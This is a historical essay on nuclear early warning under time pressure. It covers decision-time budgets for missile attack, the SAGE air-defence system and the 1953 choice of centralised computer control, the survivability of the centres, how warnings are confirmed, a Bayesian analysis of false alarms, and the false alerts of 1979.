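# Automated Decision-Making Under Time Pressure in Nuclear Early Warning, and the Case for Centralised Control

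## Why nuclear attack left so little time to decide

Nuclear early warning means detecting a nuclear attack while it is still on its way, in time to respond. An early warning system consists of the sensors, computers and staff that detect the attack and report it to the people who can act. It is part of nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and equipment through which a government warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. Nuclear command, control and communications is abbreviated as NC3.

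Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975), in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, date the American turn to automation to October 1953, when Washington decided, after a Soviet thermonuclear explosion, to build an entirely new warning system that would rely on automatic equipment. It turned to automation because each new way of delivering nuclear weapons cut the time between the first sign of an attack and the first explosion, while the work to be done in that time stayed much the same. People have disagreed ever since about how much of that work machines should do.

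### Why shooting down most of the bombers stopped being enough

Air defence in the Second World War worked by attrition. Defenders typically aimed to bring down about a tenth of the attacking aircraft, according to *The Air Force Goes Digital* (Rozee, 2015), a history of how American air defence came to use computers. This could be enough because bombers carrying ordinary explosives had to return repeatedly to do decisive damage. A force that loses a tenth of its aircraft on every raid, without replacing them, has about 35 per cent left after ten raids. *In War and Peace* (Stever, 2002), the memoir of an engineer who advised the US Air Force, attributes the British victory of 1940 to the gradual loss of German bombers.

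The wartime standard of shooting down 10 per cent of attacking bombers was no longer enough against atomic bombs. Louis Ridenour, a radar specialist from the wartime Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained why in a 1946 essay, "There Is No Defense". As Rozee summarises it, a defence that destroyed 90 per cent of an attacking force would still fail, because the bombs on the remaining aircraft could wipe out entire cities. If a hundred bombers each carried one atomic bomb, the wartime standard would let ninety through. A defence that shot down nine times as many would still let ten through, and those ten could destroy ten cities in a single raid.

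London's experience with the V-1 flying bomb supports the same conclusion. On 28 August 1944, their best day, the defenders shot down 97 of the 101 V-1s that approached England. The city could withstand the four that reached it, but could not have withstood four atomic bombs.

Ridenour's argument about cities is hard to answer, but it is weaker when applied to military targets. In *Implications for Military Policy*, the strategist Bernard Brodie (1946) wrote that the essential change the bomb made was to concentrate the violence of war into a short time. He concluded that a country's first need was a guarantee that it could retaliate, since an attacker who expects retaliation in kind has little to gain. A defence that saves only part of the retaliatory force may therefore be very valuable, even if it saves no city. The easiest way for a bomber force to survive was to be in the air when the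 attack arrived, which required warning.

### From hours to minutes

In *Is There a Defense?*, Brodie (1956) called warning the key to the whole problem. He was writing at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force. He argued that if both sides knew the warning was reliable, three or four hours would be enough to get most of the Strategic Air Command's bombers off the ground, which would make a surprise attack pointless. He valued a reliable warning of a few hours well above a much longer but ambiguous one.

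The Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radars across northern North America to detect bombers, was nearly complete by 1960. That July, the planning staff of the National Security Council expected it to give American leaders "adequate time" to decide and to get their own bombers into the air, according to a declassified document collected in *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001).

Commanders could also recall bombers, which mattered as much as the hours they took to reach their targets. Under the "positive control" procedure that President Eisenhower approved in 1958, bombers could take off on warning and fly to waiting points near the Arctic Circle, but could go no further without a second order. Commanders therefore had to decide quickly whether to launch the bombers, but had more time to decide whether to attack. A false alarm would result in a wasted flight.

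Intercontinental ballistic missiles cut the time to decide from hours to less than thirty minutes, the time they take to fly between Russia and the United States, and they cannot be recalled after launch. RAND calculated in 1954 that improved radars near the targets would give only 2.5 to 3 minutes' warning, which "would barely permit even prayer". In the early 1960s, the large northern radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System raised this to fifteen minutes at best. Satellites that detect the heat of a missile's exhaust now report a launch after about one minute. Warning of a missile attack has grown roughly tenfold since RAND's forecast, and it can hardly grow further because the sensors already cover nearly the whole flight.

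A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast has a shorter flight. Its flight time depends on how far offshore the submarine is and how flat a path the missile takes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007) describes American submarine weapons as "just minutes from their targets", and an American president would face the same problem from Russian submarines.

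### The time budget

The warning time is not the time a leader has to think. *Decision time* is what remains after everything else has taken its share:

decision time = flight time − detection − assessment − transmission of the order − launch − escape

Assessment means judging whether the warning is real, how large the attack is and where it is going. In the formula, it also includes the minutes spent finding and briefing the president. Escape is the time the defender's own missiles need to get clear of their bases. The formula applies to a government that wants to be able to launch on warning, meaning to fire its missiles after it detects an attack but before the warheads arrive. In official usage, "launch under attack" often means the same thing.

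The most detailed public figures come from *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), a timeline by a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of the posture. In Blair's account, satellites detect the Russian launch at one minute, and by the fourth minute the warning teams must state their confidence that the threat is real. Over the next five minutes, staff notify the president and bring whichever advisers they can reach into a conference. The head of Strategic Command then takes about a minute to set out the options, which brings the total to ten minutes. Sending and carrying out a launch order takes another ten: three to confirm the president's identity and to format and send the order, two for the crews to authenticate it and launch, and five for the whole salvo to leave its silos.

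The table compares these figures with a thirty-minute flight and with an assumed fifteen-minute flight for a submarine missile. The "hurried" column assumes that the president is on the line as soon as the warning teams report, with no wait for advisers.

| Minutes | Missile from Russia | Close submarine launch, normal pace | Close submarine launch, hurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 (assumed) | 15 (assumed) |
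| Detection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Assessment and reaching the president | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Briefing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Authenticating and sending the order | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Crew checks and launch | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Escape of the last missile | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Decision time** | **10** | **−5** | **0** |

For a missile that takes thirty minutes to arrive, Blair allows the president seven minutes to decide rather than ten, because the first warheads may land at the twenty-seventh minute. The attack may still be unconfirmed for part of that time. The United States looks for dual phenomenology, which means that two kinds of sensor, working on different physical principles, must both detect the attack. In Blair's timeline, ground radars pick up the missiles between the tenth and fifteenth minutes and the president must choose by the seventeenth, so in the worst case two minutes remain after confirmation.

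The flight time at which the submarine columns reach zero matters more than their exact entries. At the normal pace the fixed steps take twenty minutes, so a missile with a shorter flight leaves no time to decide. Rushing them reduces this to fifteen minutes. If the flight were shorter still, a president who wanted every land-based missile to escape would have to give the order before the briefing ended or, with a flight of under fourteen minutes, before the warning teams had reported.

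Such a shot may not be aimed at missile silos, however. A submarine close to the coast is also well placed for *decapitation*, an attack that destroys the leaders or communications needed to order retaliation. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) identify an attack on the national leadership as the most worrying case for decision time. In that case, the order only has to leave Washington before the warhead arrives. On the same assumed flight of fifteen minutes, that leaves two minutes to decide at the normal pace and seven in the hurried version. With a ten-minute flight, the hurried version leaves two minutes.

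The fifteen minutes of radar warning is an official figure. In 1961 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, assured a senator that this was enough time for assessment, a conference with the president, the order, and the launch of all the alert bombers and many of the missiles. Burr has reason to doubt this, because the early liquid-fuelled missiles could take up to the full fifteen minutes to react. The claim became more plausible later with the solid-fuelled Minuteman, which was ready in seconds.

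Figures for how long the president would have to decide, by contrast, are analysts' estimates. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives less than ten minutes and attributes the number to analysts. Andrew Brown, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, cites a figure of at most twelve minutes from a commission of the disarmament group Global Zero. Burr estimates that President Carter would have had three to seven minutes if one false alarm had reached him. The estimates differ partly because the writers start and stop the clock at different points.

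### Who or what acts in those minutes

Arguments about automation usually concern the person's role. With a *human in the loop*, the machine cannot act until a person approves each action. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts by itself, but a person may stop it. With a *human out of the loop*, nobody is involved once the system is switched on. Waiting for approval delays action by minutes, whereas a veto adds no delay unless someone uses it, so designers under time pressure find the veto attractive. A veto that must be used within a few seconds may be of little use, though, and approval can also fail as a safeguard if the person suffers from *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

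"Centralised control" is a looser term that writers use for quite different arrangements. It can mean that a single centre collects the reports from all the sensors, or that a centre tells each interceptor what to attack. SAGE, the American air-defence computer network of the late 1950s, did both for the area under each of its centres. *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar, 2019) describes how its computers processed data from many radars and helped operators to track and intercept aircraft. The term can also mean that only one authority may release nuclear weapons. *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, by Jeffrey Lewis, describes the American rule that the president alone may give the order, with no second vote required.

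A country can centralise the authority to respond to an attack without centralising the warning data. In Blair's timeline, the satellites send their data to several command centres at once, so many people see the attack, though only one person is authorised to order a response.

### Four ways to meet a short deadline

A government that finds this too little time can automate. Computers can speed up detection, assessment and transmission, which gives the president more time to decide. Taken to its end, the same reasoning would lead the government to automate the decision too.

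A state can *predelegate*, giving subordinate commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. This removes the need to find and brief one person in time, and it makes a decapitation strike less effective because killing the leader no longer prevents retaliation. It also increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake.

A state can *centralise*, sending a single picture of the attack to one person who can decide without consulting anyone. Blair's timeline describes a process close to this, in which ten or more senior officials may join the conference but only listen unless the president asks for their views. The weakness is that one bomb could throw the response into confusion. Brodie warned of this in 1946, because the United States kept its whole executive and its top commanders in a single city.

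A country can also build forces able to survive an attack and retaliate afterwards, so that it no longer has to subtract the time needed for launch and escape from the flight time of the enemy's missiles. The United States has such forces to some extent. In Blair's timeline, its submarines begin to fire between the thirty-fifth and fortieth minute, after the first Russian warheads have landed. Brown would have the president plan to absorb an attack first and retaliate over days. Chambers and colleagues agree that survivable forces reduce the urgency, but they would keep the option of a prompt launch, partly for its deterrent effect. They also warn that after an attack the president may be unable to communicate with the surviving forces.

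## SAGE and the choice of central computer control

SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) met its short deadline by processing radar data automatically and directing the air battle centrally. But it could not survive a missile attack, and by the time its last centre opened in December 1961, the Air Force was already planning how to fight without it.

### What was wrong with plotting by hand

Before SAGE, an operator at each radar station watched for echoes on a screen and read their positions over a telephone. A plotter at a control centre marked them on a large board, and a controller worked out where to send the fighters and told the pilots by radio. A bomber flying at 600 miles an hour covers ten miles a minute, so if a position takes two minutes to reach the board, the mark is twenty miles behind the aircraft. In a mass raid the delay would grow, because echoes would appear faster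 than people could pass on their positions.

Low-flying bombers made this worse. A ground radar can detect an aircraft at 500 feet only within about thirty miles, because of the curve of the earth. Covering low altitudes therefore took many small "gap-filler" radars between the large ones, and a bomber would cross each one's coverage in about six minutes at most. To follow a raid, the plotters would have had to match every aircraft's echo leaving one screen with its echo appearing on the next.

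At the end of 1950 the United States was building a network of 75 radar stations. *The Birth of SAGE*, McMullen's official history for the Air Defense Command, reports that critics, drawing on wartime experience and post-war exercises, claimed the network would stop between 5 and 30 per cent of an attacking force. The width of that range suggests that nobody knew the true figure. Even stopping 30 per cent would be little comfort once each bomber could carry an atomic bomb, as Ridenour had argued.

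### The Valley committee and Project Charles

In November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test, George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote to the Air Force's scientific advisers about the poor state of the radar defences. The Air Force put him in charge of a committee of seven academic scientists. Rozee recounts that the committee considered spreading microphones across the country and having pilots ram the tails of their fighters through the wings of bombers, before Valley settled on connecting the radars to a digital computer by telephone line.

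MIT happened to be building a suitable computer, Whirlwind. It had begun as a flight simulator for the Navy, which was cutting its funds, and it could keep pace with events. Most military computers of the time were analogue, representing a quantity by a voltage or the position of a gear. The electromechanical ones used relays that took 1 to 10 milliseconds to switch, and their small measurement errors grew with the size of the machine. Whirlwind used vacuum tubes, which switched far faster, and it handled numbers as digits. By September 1950, its engineers could feed in radar data, process it and show the result on a screen.

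MIT's leaders did not want to set up a large laboratory on the basis of one small committee's work, so they asked for a broader study first. Project Charles began in February 1951 with 28 scientists and engineers, 11 of them from MIT's faculty, and reported that August. Its director, F. W. Loomis, could point to no new invention comparable with radar, which was still weak at covering low altitudes and telling friend from foe, but he expected the high-speed digital computer to have "an important place in air defense". The report proposed a trial with Whirlwind and 10 to 15 radars on Cape Cod, and predicted that an automated system covering one air division, a regional command, could be ready by the end of 1956. MIT set up Lincoln Laboratory to do the work. The first sector opened in June 1958, a year and a half later than predicted.

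The claims became bolder in the summer of 1952, when about thirty scientists met to review Lincoln's progress. They concluded that existing and planned defences could destroy at most 20 per cent of the attackers, and that a concentrated effort could raise this to between 60 and 70 per cent. Out of a hundred bombers, thirty or forty would then get through instead of eighty. The estimate assumed technical breakthroughs that had yet to happen. Many of the scientists also had a reason to favour a high figure, because they hoped that a strong defence would lessen the role of nuclear bombers. Rozee quotes one scientist who later admitted, "We all knew the conclusions we wanted to reach."

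### What the Soviet hydrogen bomb settled

General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, told Congress in March 1953 that a defence able to stop 25 per cent of attackers would be highly capable. He noted that Germany had lost only 6 to 8 per cent of its bombers in the Battle of Britain, though this was a poor comparison with a nuclear raid. His stronger argument was that spending heavily to improve on 25 per cent would leave less money for the American bomber force, which he considered the country's best defence.

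The new Eisenhower administration, which had promised to cut spending, was split. In July 1953 a committee under General Harold Bull found the existing plans entirely inadequate and estimated that the necessary improvements would cost $18 billion to $25 billion over five years. The National Security Council did not react until it learned in August that the Soviet Union had exploded a thermonuclear device. On 6 October it approved a five-year programme of about $20 billion, which included automatic data handling.

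McMullen writes that the test "apparently" dissolved the opposition within the administration, and he is right to be cautious, because the evidence is mostly the timing. The reasoning was probably that a hydrogen bomb made every bomber that got through far more destructive, which justified spending much more to stop a few more of them. Many Air Force officers remained unenthusiastic even then.

The test helps explain why the government paid for automation, but it cannot explain why the automation was centralised, since the Air Force had already decided that in May, three months earlier.

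### Michigan against MIT

The rival design, the Air Defense Integrated System (ADIS), came from the University of Michigan's Willow Run Research Center and built on a British system for displaying radar data. Michigan proposed to send the data between sites electronically and to give controllers analogue devices for working out interception courses. About 25 direction centres across the country would each run the air battle in their own area. MIT's design, then called the Lincoln Transition System, would have used fewer than ten. ADIS centralised threat evaluation but left data processing and weapons control to the local sites, whereas MIT's design centralised all three.

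The argument for MIT's design was that one site could monitor and control a wide area. Project Charles had rejected the British system because it served only a single radar or a close group of them, and so could not do this. When a bomber crosses from one centre's area into another's, the two centres must agree on which will intercept it, or both may send fighters, or neither. A concentrated raid could also overwhelm one small centre while its neighbours had fighters to spare. Boundaries soon became a problem for SAGE's planners too. Their first map, in January 1954, divided the areas around Washington and Chicago without making clear which commander was responsible for what, and they began to redraw it within a month.

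Michigan's case was partly about survival. Harry Goode, who directed Willow Run, believed in a decentralised defence. If the centres covered equal areas, losing one of 25 would open 4 per cent of the country, while losing one of ten would open 10 per cent. ADIS was also cheaper and nearer to completion. Jay Forrester, who led the work on Whirlwind, recalled that MIT's estimate was for perhaps ten times the money and five times the time. General Benjamin Chidlaw, the head of the Air Defense Command, wanted a system ready in 1955 and suggested reserving the more automated one for defence against ballistic missiles.

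ADIS also suited the officers who would use it. They knew analogue computers from gunsights and aircraft instruments, and Goode had deliberately kept his design close to the existing network of radar sites. Rozee describes how officers used to commanding people distrusted a machine that would analyse the battle and issue orders. Pilots whose course was set by a computer might also wonder why the Air Force still needed them.

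The contest tied the choice of digital computers to the choice of a few large centres, though the two could have been made separately. Digital computers were better at following many aircraft at once, but they could have been spread across a larger number of small centres. That would have sacrificed some coordination but left more of the defence standing after an attack. Neither laboratory offered this in 1953, probably because a digital computer that was powerful enough then filled much of a building and cost millions of dollars.

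The Air Force chose between the two systems without measuring one against the other. James Killian, MIT's president, complained to the Secretary of the Air Force about Michigan's competing programme and wrote that "we stand ready to withdraw". IBM, which was working on Lincoln's computer, would give Michigan only limited help. A group of generals visited both laboratories. At MIT they watched Whirlwind direct live interceptions and heard the pilots over loudspeakers, and at Willow Run they watched pens trace simulated ones. Most of the generals found the simulation just as impressive, which annoyed Valley.

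On 6 May 1953 Lieutenant General Earle Partridge, who ran the Air Force's research command, told Chidlaw that the Air Force would back the Lincoln system alone, "for reasons which will not be enumerated here". Valley later credited the decision to his having shouted Goode down at a conference in England. Rozee's explanation, that the Air Force needed to keep MIT and that MIT had powerful supporters, is more convincing, but it is still an inference from the sequence of events. The record does show that the Air Force chose central control without publishing, or perhaps making, a comparison of how the two designs would perform in a war.

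### One aircraft through a direction centre

The "semi-automatic" in SAGE's name was accurate. The table shows how an unknown aircraft was handled at a direction centre, the concrete blockhouse from which the Air Force ran each sector.

| Step | What the equipment did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A transmitting set at the radar site turned the echo into a digital message and sent it down a telephone line | Operators at the site helped to measure the aircraft's height with a second radar |
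| Tracking | The central computer joined successive echoes into a track and predicted the next position | Operators started tracks that the computer had missed and untangled those it had confused |
| Identification | The computer compared the track with flight plans | Clerks entered the flight plans, and an officer ruled on tracks that matched none of them |
| Assignment | The computer calculated which weapons could reach the target | A weapons director chose one, using a light-sensitive "gun" pointed at the screen |
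| Guidance | The computer worked out an interception course, kept correcting it, and sent it by radio | A controller watched the interception and could speak to the pilot |
| Attack | A missile homed in with its own radar | In a manned fighter, the pilot found the target and fired |

The computer took over the calculations that someone would otherwise have had to repeat every few seconds for every aircraft. People still decided whether an aircraft was hostile and what to send against it, which they usually had to do only once per aircraft. A person therefore made these decisions before any weapon left the ground, but depended on the computer's picture and had little time to check it.

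The choice of weapon affected how much people could correct a mistake later. A fighter pilot sent after the wrong aircraft might still recognise it and turn away. BOMARC was an unpiloted winged missile, which SAGE guided towards its target until the missile's own radar took over. After launch, nobody was close enough to see the target. Michigan also helped develop BOMARC, and the "MARC" in its name stands for the university's Aeronautical Research Center, from which Willow Run had grown.

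### What the tests could show

From the spring of 1952, Lincoln Laboratory ran interceptions over Cape Cod using six bombers, three interceptors and a company of airmen lent by the Air Force. By the end of 1953 it was preparing trials with up to 64 tracks from one long-range and two short-range radars. The flights showed that a computer could follow aircraft and steer fighters to them, which many engineers had doubted. They provided little evidence of how the system would handle a mass raid, and the Strategic Air Command crews playing the enemy did not try to destroy the radars.

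One of the main reasons for building large centres was to handle mass raids, but the first ones had less capacity than planned. In 1956 Lincoln found that the computer's memory was too small and recommended enlarging it from 8,000 registers to 65,000. Until that was done, each centre could follow about 100 aircraft at once, a quarter of the specified 400. Michigan had promised about 100 for each of its smaller sites, though it never had to deliver that capacity. Partridge, who by then commanded the country's air defences, wanted SAGE running with whatever capacity it had, because he thought even a degraded version would be far better than plotting by hand.

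The computer's limits also affected how many direction centres SAGE needed. A computer that took in two large radars could also handle 22 small gap-filler radars, and each additional large radar reduced that number by five. From these limits, the planners first calculated that the country needed 46 direction centres. They cut the number as they found that the computer could accept more radars than they had thought, and as money ran short. Rozee counts 24 in the final system, close to the 25 that Michigan had proposed. The final system kept the few higher control centres as "combat centers", each supervising several sectors. SAGE as built was thus less centralised than the design the Air Force had chosen, although a single pair of computers still held the picture for each sector.

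Rozee concludes that SAGE never worked, because bombers could easily have jammed its radars. But McMullen, in *Command and Control Planning*, his sequel to the earlier history, says it greatly increased the efficiency of radar surveillance. Both may be right. SAGE could have followed aircraft in peacetime much better than the plotters did and still have failed against an enemy that jammed it. No Soviet attack ever tested it, so no one can know that it never worked.

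### The Army's objection

The sharpest argument about central control came after the Air Force had chosen SAGE. The Army's Nike missiles defended particular cities and bases, and the Air Force wanted SAGE to assign each battery its targets. In December 1955 the commander of those batteries, Lieutenant General S. R. Mickelsen, objected that an enemy would probably jam the radars or cut the communications that SAGE depended on. The plan did not adequately provide for dividing targets among the batteries if that happened. His missiles reached their targets quickly and the crews could switch targets almost at once, but they would lose this advantage if they had to wait for instructions.

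Partridge replied that the country might never have enough firepower and had to avoid wasting any. To see how much uncoordinated batteries could waste, suppose that ten batteries face ten bombers and each battery picks one at random. The chance that all ten overlook a given bomber is (9/10)¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so on average three or four bombers would have nobody shooting at them. If a centre assigned a different bomber to each battery, every bomber would be targeted. Real batteries would do better than chance, because they could divide the sky between them beforehand, but they would still waste some shots by firing at the same bomber.

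Partridge's argument holds while the radars and telephone lines work, and Mickelsen's holds once they fail. In June 1956 Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, gave SAGE control of all air-defence weapons but let the Army keep its own control system, Missile Master, and required SAGE to send its orders through it. Partridge had considered Missile Master an unnecessary duplication. Four years later, planners proposed using it to control the Nike batteries if SAGE was lost.

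### The centres as targets

An early version of the design would have been harder to destroy. In January 1953 Lincoln favoured three computers for each sector, at separate sites, each receiving the same data and able to run the whole battle. The Air Defense Command judged this too expensive in staff and communications and asked for all three in one place. Lincoln replied that the switching equipment would delay the programme by at least a year, and they settled on two computers side by side, sharing input, output and displays. The second could take over if the first broke down, but one bomb would destroy both. A pair cost $11.8 million, compared with $6.3 million for a single machine.

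This was a tolerable risk as long as only bombers could attack, since they would have to get past the defences to reach a centre. Intercontinental missiles could arrive hours before the bombers, and SAGE could neither detect nor stop them. A "mere handful" of missiles, in McMullen's words, could cripple the defence against aircraft. The Soviet Union might not have had to aim at the centres. *BUIC III System Analysis* (1968), a study of the later backup system, points out that many centres stood near bomber bases, so missiles fired at the bases would probably have destroyed those centres too.

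The Air Defense Command first proposed to put the computers underground. Its plan of November 1958 called for ten Super Combat Centers, one of them in Canada, with transistorised computers that IBM expected to run seven times as fast as the old ones. Each center would supervise an area about a thousand miles square and could take over the work of all its sectors if their own centres failed. The American part of the programme would cost $2.467 billion up to 1964, about 12 per cent more than unprotected SAGE. A revised plan raised the blast pressure that the buildings had to withstand from 100 to 200 pounds per square inch.

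That revision was out of date on the day it appeared, 19 June 1959, because the Department of Defense cut the number of centres to seven the same day. In March 1960 the Air Force cancelled them all, citing a shortage of money and more urgent needs. The Air Defense Command had argued that the unprotected system would cost more, which contradicted its own 1958 estimate. The underground centres would have been stronger, but the defence would still have depended on a few known places.

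The replacement was a network of smaller sites called Backup Interceptor Control, or BUIC. Its first phase, which began operating at the end of 1962, returned to manual control at radar stations. The second phase would give the sites small computers. The planners put every site at least 15 miles from an expected target. They connected no more than five radars to each site to keep the equipment small and cheap, which would limit a site to following 40 aircraft and conducting ten interceptions at a time.

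Planners disagreed about how many sites were needed. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, wanted 70, the Air Defense Command wanted 29, and the January 1962 plan set the number at 34. Canada preferred one for each of the 22 sectors to save on running costs, but conceded that this would make each site a more attractive target. NORAD also proposed 38 mobile units, each moving at random among three locations about 25 miles apart, so that an attacker would not know where to aim. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, called the idea imaginative but declined to fund it.

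By October 1963 the Air Force expected to have only ten computerised backup centres in mid-1965. General John Gerhart, who commanded continental air defence, calculated that together they could control about 100 interceptions, enough for fewer than a tenth of the weapons available. He also objected to closing more SAGE centres, because neighbouring centres would no longer be able to cover for one another.

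Gerhart's figures show that dispersal had drawbacks, and Partridge had been right that coordination was worth having. But the need for speed does not explain why the Air Force had put so much in each building. SAGE saved most of its minutes by replacing voices and plotting boards with digital messages and automatic tracking, which a small computerised centre could also do. The large centre added the ability to coordinate weapons over a wide area, which the defence would lose as soon as a missile hit the centre. The large centre may have looked like a good choice in 1953, because no small computer was powerful enough. But Chidlaw had raised the missile threat in 1952, before the Air Force made its choice.

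In May 1961 the Pentagon's research office recommended keeping SAGE only as a "pre-battle" system and spending much of the money meant for better bomber-warning radars on a backup that could survive an attack. The central computers would have monitored the airspace until the attack began, and the smaller sites would then have directed the battle.

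## How missile warnings are produced, checked and sometimes wrong

NORAD could do little against missiles except detect an attack and warn the people able to respond. Its headquarters moved into a complex under Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, in 1966 and became the centre of a worldwide network of satellites, radars and computers. Much of what the public knows about that network comes from its mistakes, including a series of false alarms investigated by Senators Hart and Goldwater. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), described how a warning travelled from the first sensor to the president.

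### From the satellite to the president

The satellites normally give the first warning, and a computer compares the infrared signal with those of earlier Soviet launches. Ground radars then track the missile itself. In 1980 the PAVE PAWS radars on the American coasts would have detected submarine-launched missiles within minutes. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System would have picked up intercontinental missiles several minutes later, and PARCS, a radar in North Dakota, would have seen them near the end of their flight.

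Two-sensor confirmation works because different things cause false alarms in each kind of sensor. Reflected sunlight can look like missile exhaust to an infrared sensor, but there is nothing for a radar to track. Falling space debris can look like a warhead on radar, but there was no recent launch for a satellite to detect.

The order in which sensors report also helps show whether a warning is real. In June 1978 PARCS reported a possible attack, and NORAD found a computer mistake within seven minutes. William Odom, military assistant to US national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, noted in a *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) that an attack had been very unlikely from the start because PARCS was one of the last sensors in the sequence.

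The satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars sent their data directly to four command posts: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's alternate centre in Maryland. All the other radars reported only to NORAD, which analysed their data and sent the results to the other three. An officer at SAC could therefore check NORAD's report of a submarine attack against the original data, but had to rely on NORAD's analysis for what the northern radars had detected.

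All of this happened automatically, up to the display of numbers on the screens. People then held telephone conferences, at three levels, to judge whether the numbers indicated an attack. The counts below come from Hart and Goldwater and cover January 1979 to June 1980.

| Conference | Who took part | Purpose | Number held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four command posts | To evaluate what the sensors had reported | 3,703 routine, 147 for possible threats |
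| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | To judge the threat and begin protecting the forces | 4 |
| Missile attack | The president and all senior officials | To decide on a response | 0, then or at any earlier time |

Duty officers met about twice a week over a possible attack on North America. NORAD's commander decided whether there was a threat. If he had medium or high confidence that there was, a threat assessment conference was to become a missile attack conference immediately.

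SAC did not have to wait for any of this. Its duty officer had instructions to send the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft on any indication of a missile attack, which left the officer almost no discretion in giving the order.

The Soviet chain had a similar outline, though much less about it is public. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a ring of ground radars that might give Soviet leaders 15 minutes to decide. In 1983 the Soviet Union added satellites, hoping to extend this to about 30 minutes. Officers in a bunker south of Moscow checked the satellites' warnings and forwarded those they judged valid to the main early-warning command centre. The General Staff may also have received the warnings automatically.

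### How much an alarm proves

An officer looking at an alarm needs to know how likely it is that an attack is under way. The sensor's accuracy alone cannot answer this, because the answer also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

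The vertical bar means "given". P(attack), without a bar, is the prior probability, the chance of an attack before anyone has seen the alarm.

Nobody knows the true values, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000, or about one attack in 274 years. Suppose also that the satellites detect 99 per cent of attacks and raise a serious false alarm on one day in 200, or nearly twice a year. In 100,000 days there would be about 500 false alarms and one attack, so the chance that any given alarm is real is about 1 in 500, even though the satellites almost never miss an attack.

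A second sensor, a radar that is just as good and just as prone to false alarms, could confirm a false satellite alarm by chance only if its own false alarm occurred at nearly the same time. If the two must fall within the same ten minutes, the chance is 1/200 × 10/1,440, or about 1 in 29,000. When both sensors report an attack, the probability that it is real rises to 98 per cent.

The table gives the results for an ordinary day and for a crisis in which the chance of an attack has risen to 1 in 1,000 a day.

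| What the staff see | Chance of a real attack, ordinary day | Chance of a real attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| The satellites alone report an attack | 1 in 500 | 1 in 6 |
| An independent radar agrees | 98% | 99.98% |
| The radar agrees, but 1% of the satellites' false alarms have a cause that affects both | 16% | 95% |
| A second display agrees, but it has the same faulty source | 1 in 500 | 1 in 6 |
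| The radar should see the attack by now and does not | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500 |

The third row shows that the radar's agreement would be much weaker evidence of an attack if even one in a hundred of the satellites' false alarms came from a fault that also affected the radar's reports, such as an error in a computer that handled both. When the same fault feeds every display, agreement between them adds no evidence, because they would all show the same false attack. Four command posts showing the same attack may therefore provide no more evidence than one.

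During a crisis, an officer would be right to take the same alarm far more seriously, even though the equipment is no more reliable than it was the week before. But a crisis may also produce more false alarms, because both sides move forces and hold exercises, and this would lower the figures in the last column.

The right response depends on the consequences of acting as well as on these probabilities. A chance of 1 in 500 may justify starting the bombers' engines, which uses some fuel and can be stopped at any time, but it could hardly justify firing missiles. The graded conferences follow this logic by matching weak evidence with minor, reversible actions. Whether even a confirmed warning should lead to a launch is a separate dispute.

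Lowering the false alarm rate can increase the risk of missing a real launch. Hart and Goldwater describe a continuing problem of keeping the satellites sensitive enough to detect every launch without overwhelming the staff with irrelevant signals.

A real alarm shows how easily people can confuse the quantities in Bayes' rule. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon put Odom into a threat assessment conference, which he described the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). One of three radars on the West Coast had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom heard NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system, and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. Confidence that a radar is working is different from confidence that an attack is happening. The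 duty officer at the Pentagon decided not to bring in Brzezinski and the Secretary of Defense because no second radar had confirmed the track.

Hart and Goldwater attribute that alarm to a rocket body falling out of orbit. Two days after the alarm, Odom reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that further investigation had made this explanation seem less likely, and that there was no evidence of a malfunction either. The duty officer had correctly rejected the warning without knowing its cause.

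### Test data on the live displays, 1979

The alarm of 9 November 1979 began when a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack got into the live warning system in NORAD's computers. The system then sent it on to the other command posts, as it was designed to do. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) contains the official account that Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, gave President Carter. The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed details inconsistent with a real attack, and at about the same time NORAD's staff began to notice them too. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles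 on their way, but the radars had detected none. The conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts this at eight minutes and reports that the test data ran for three.

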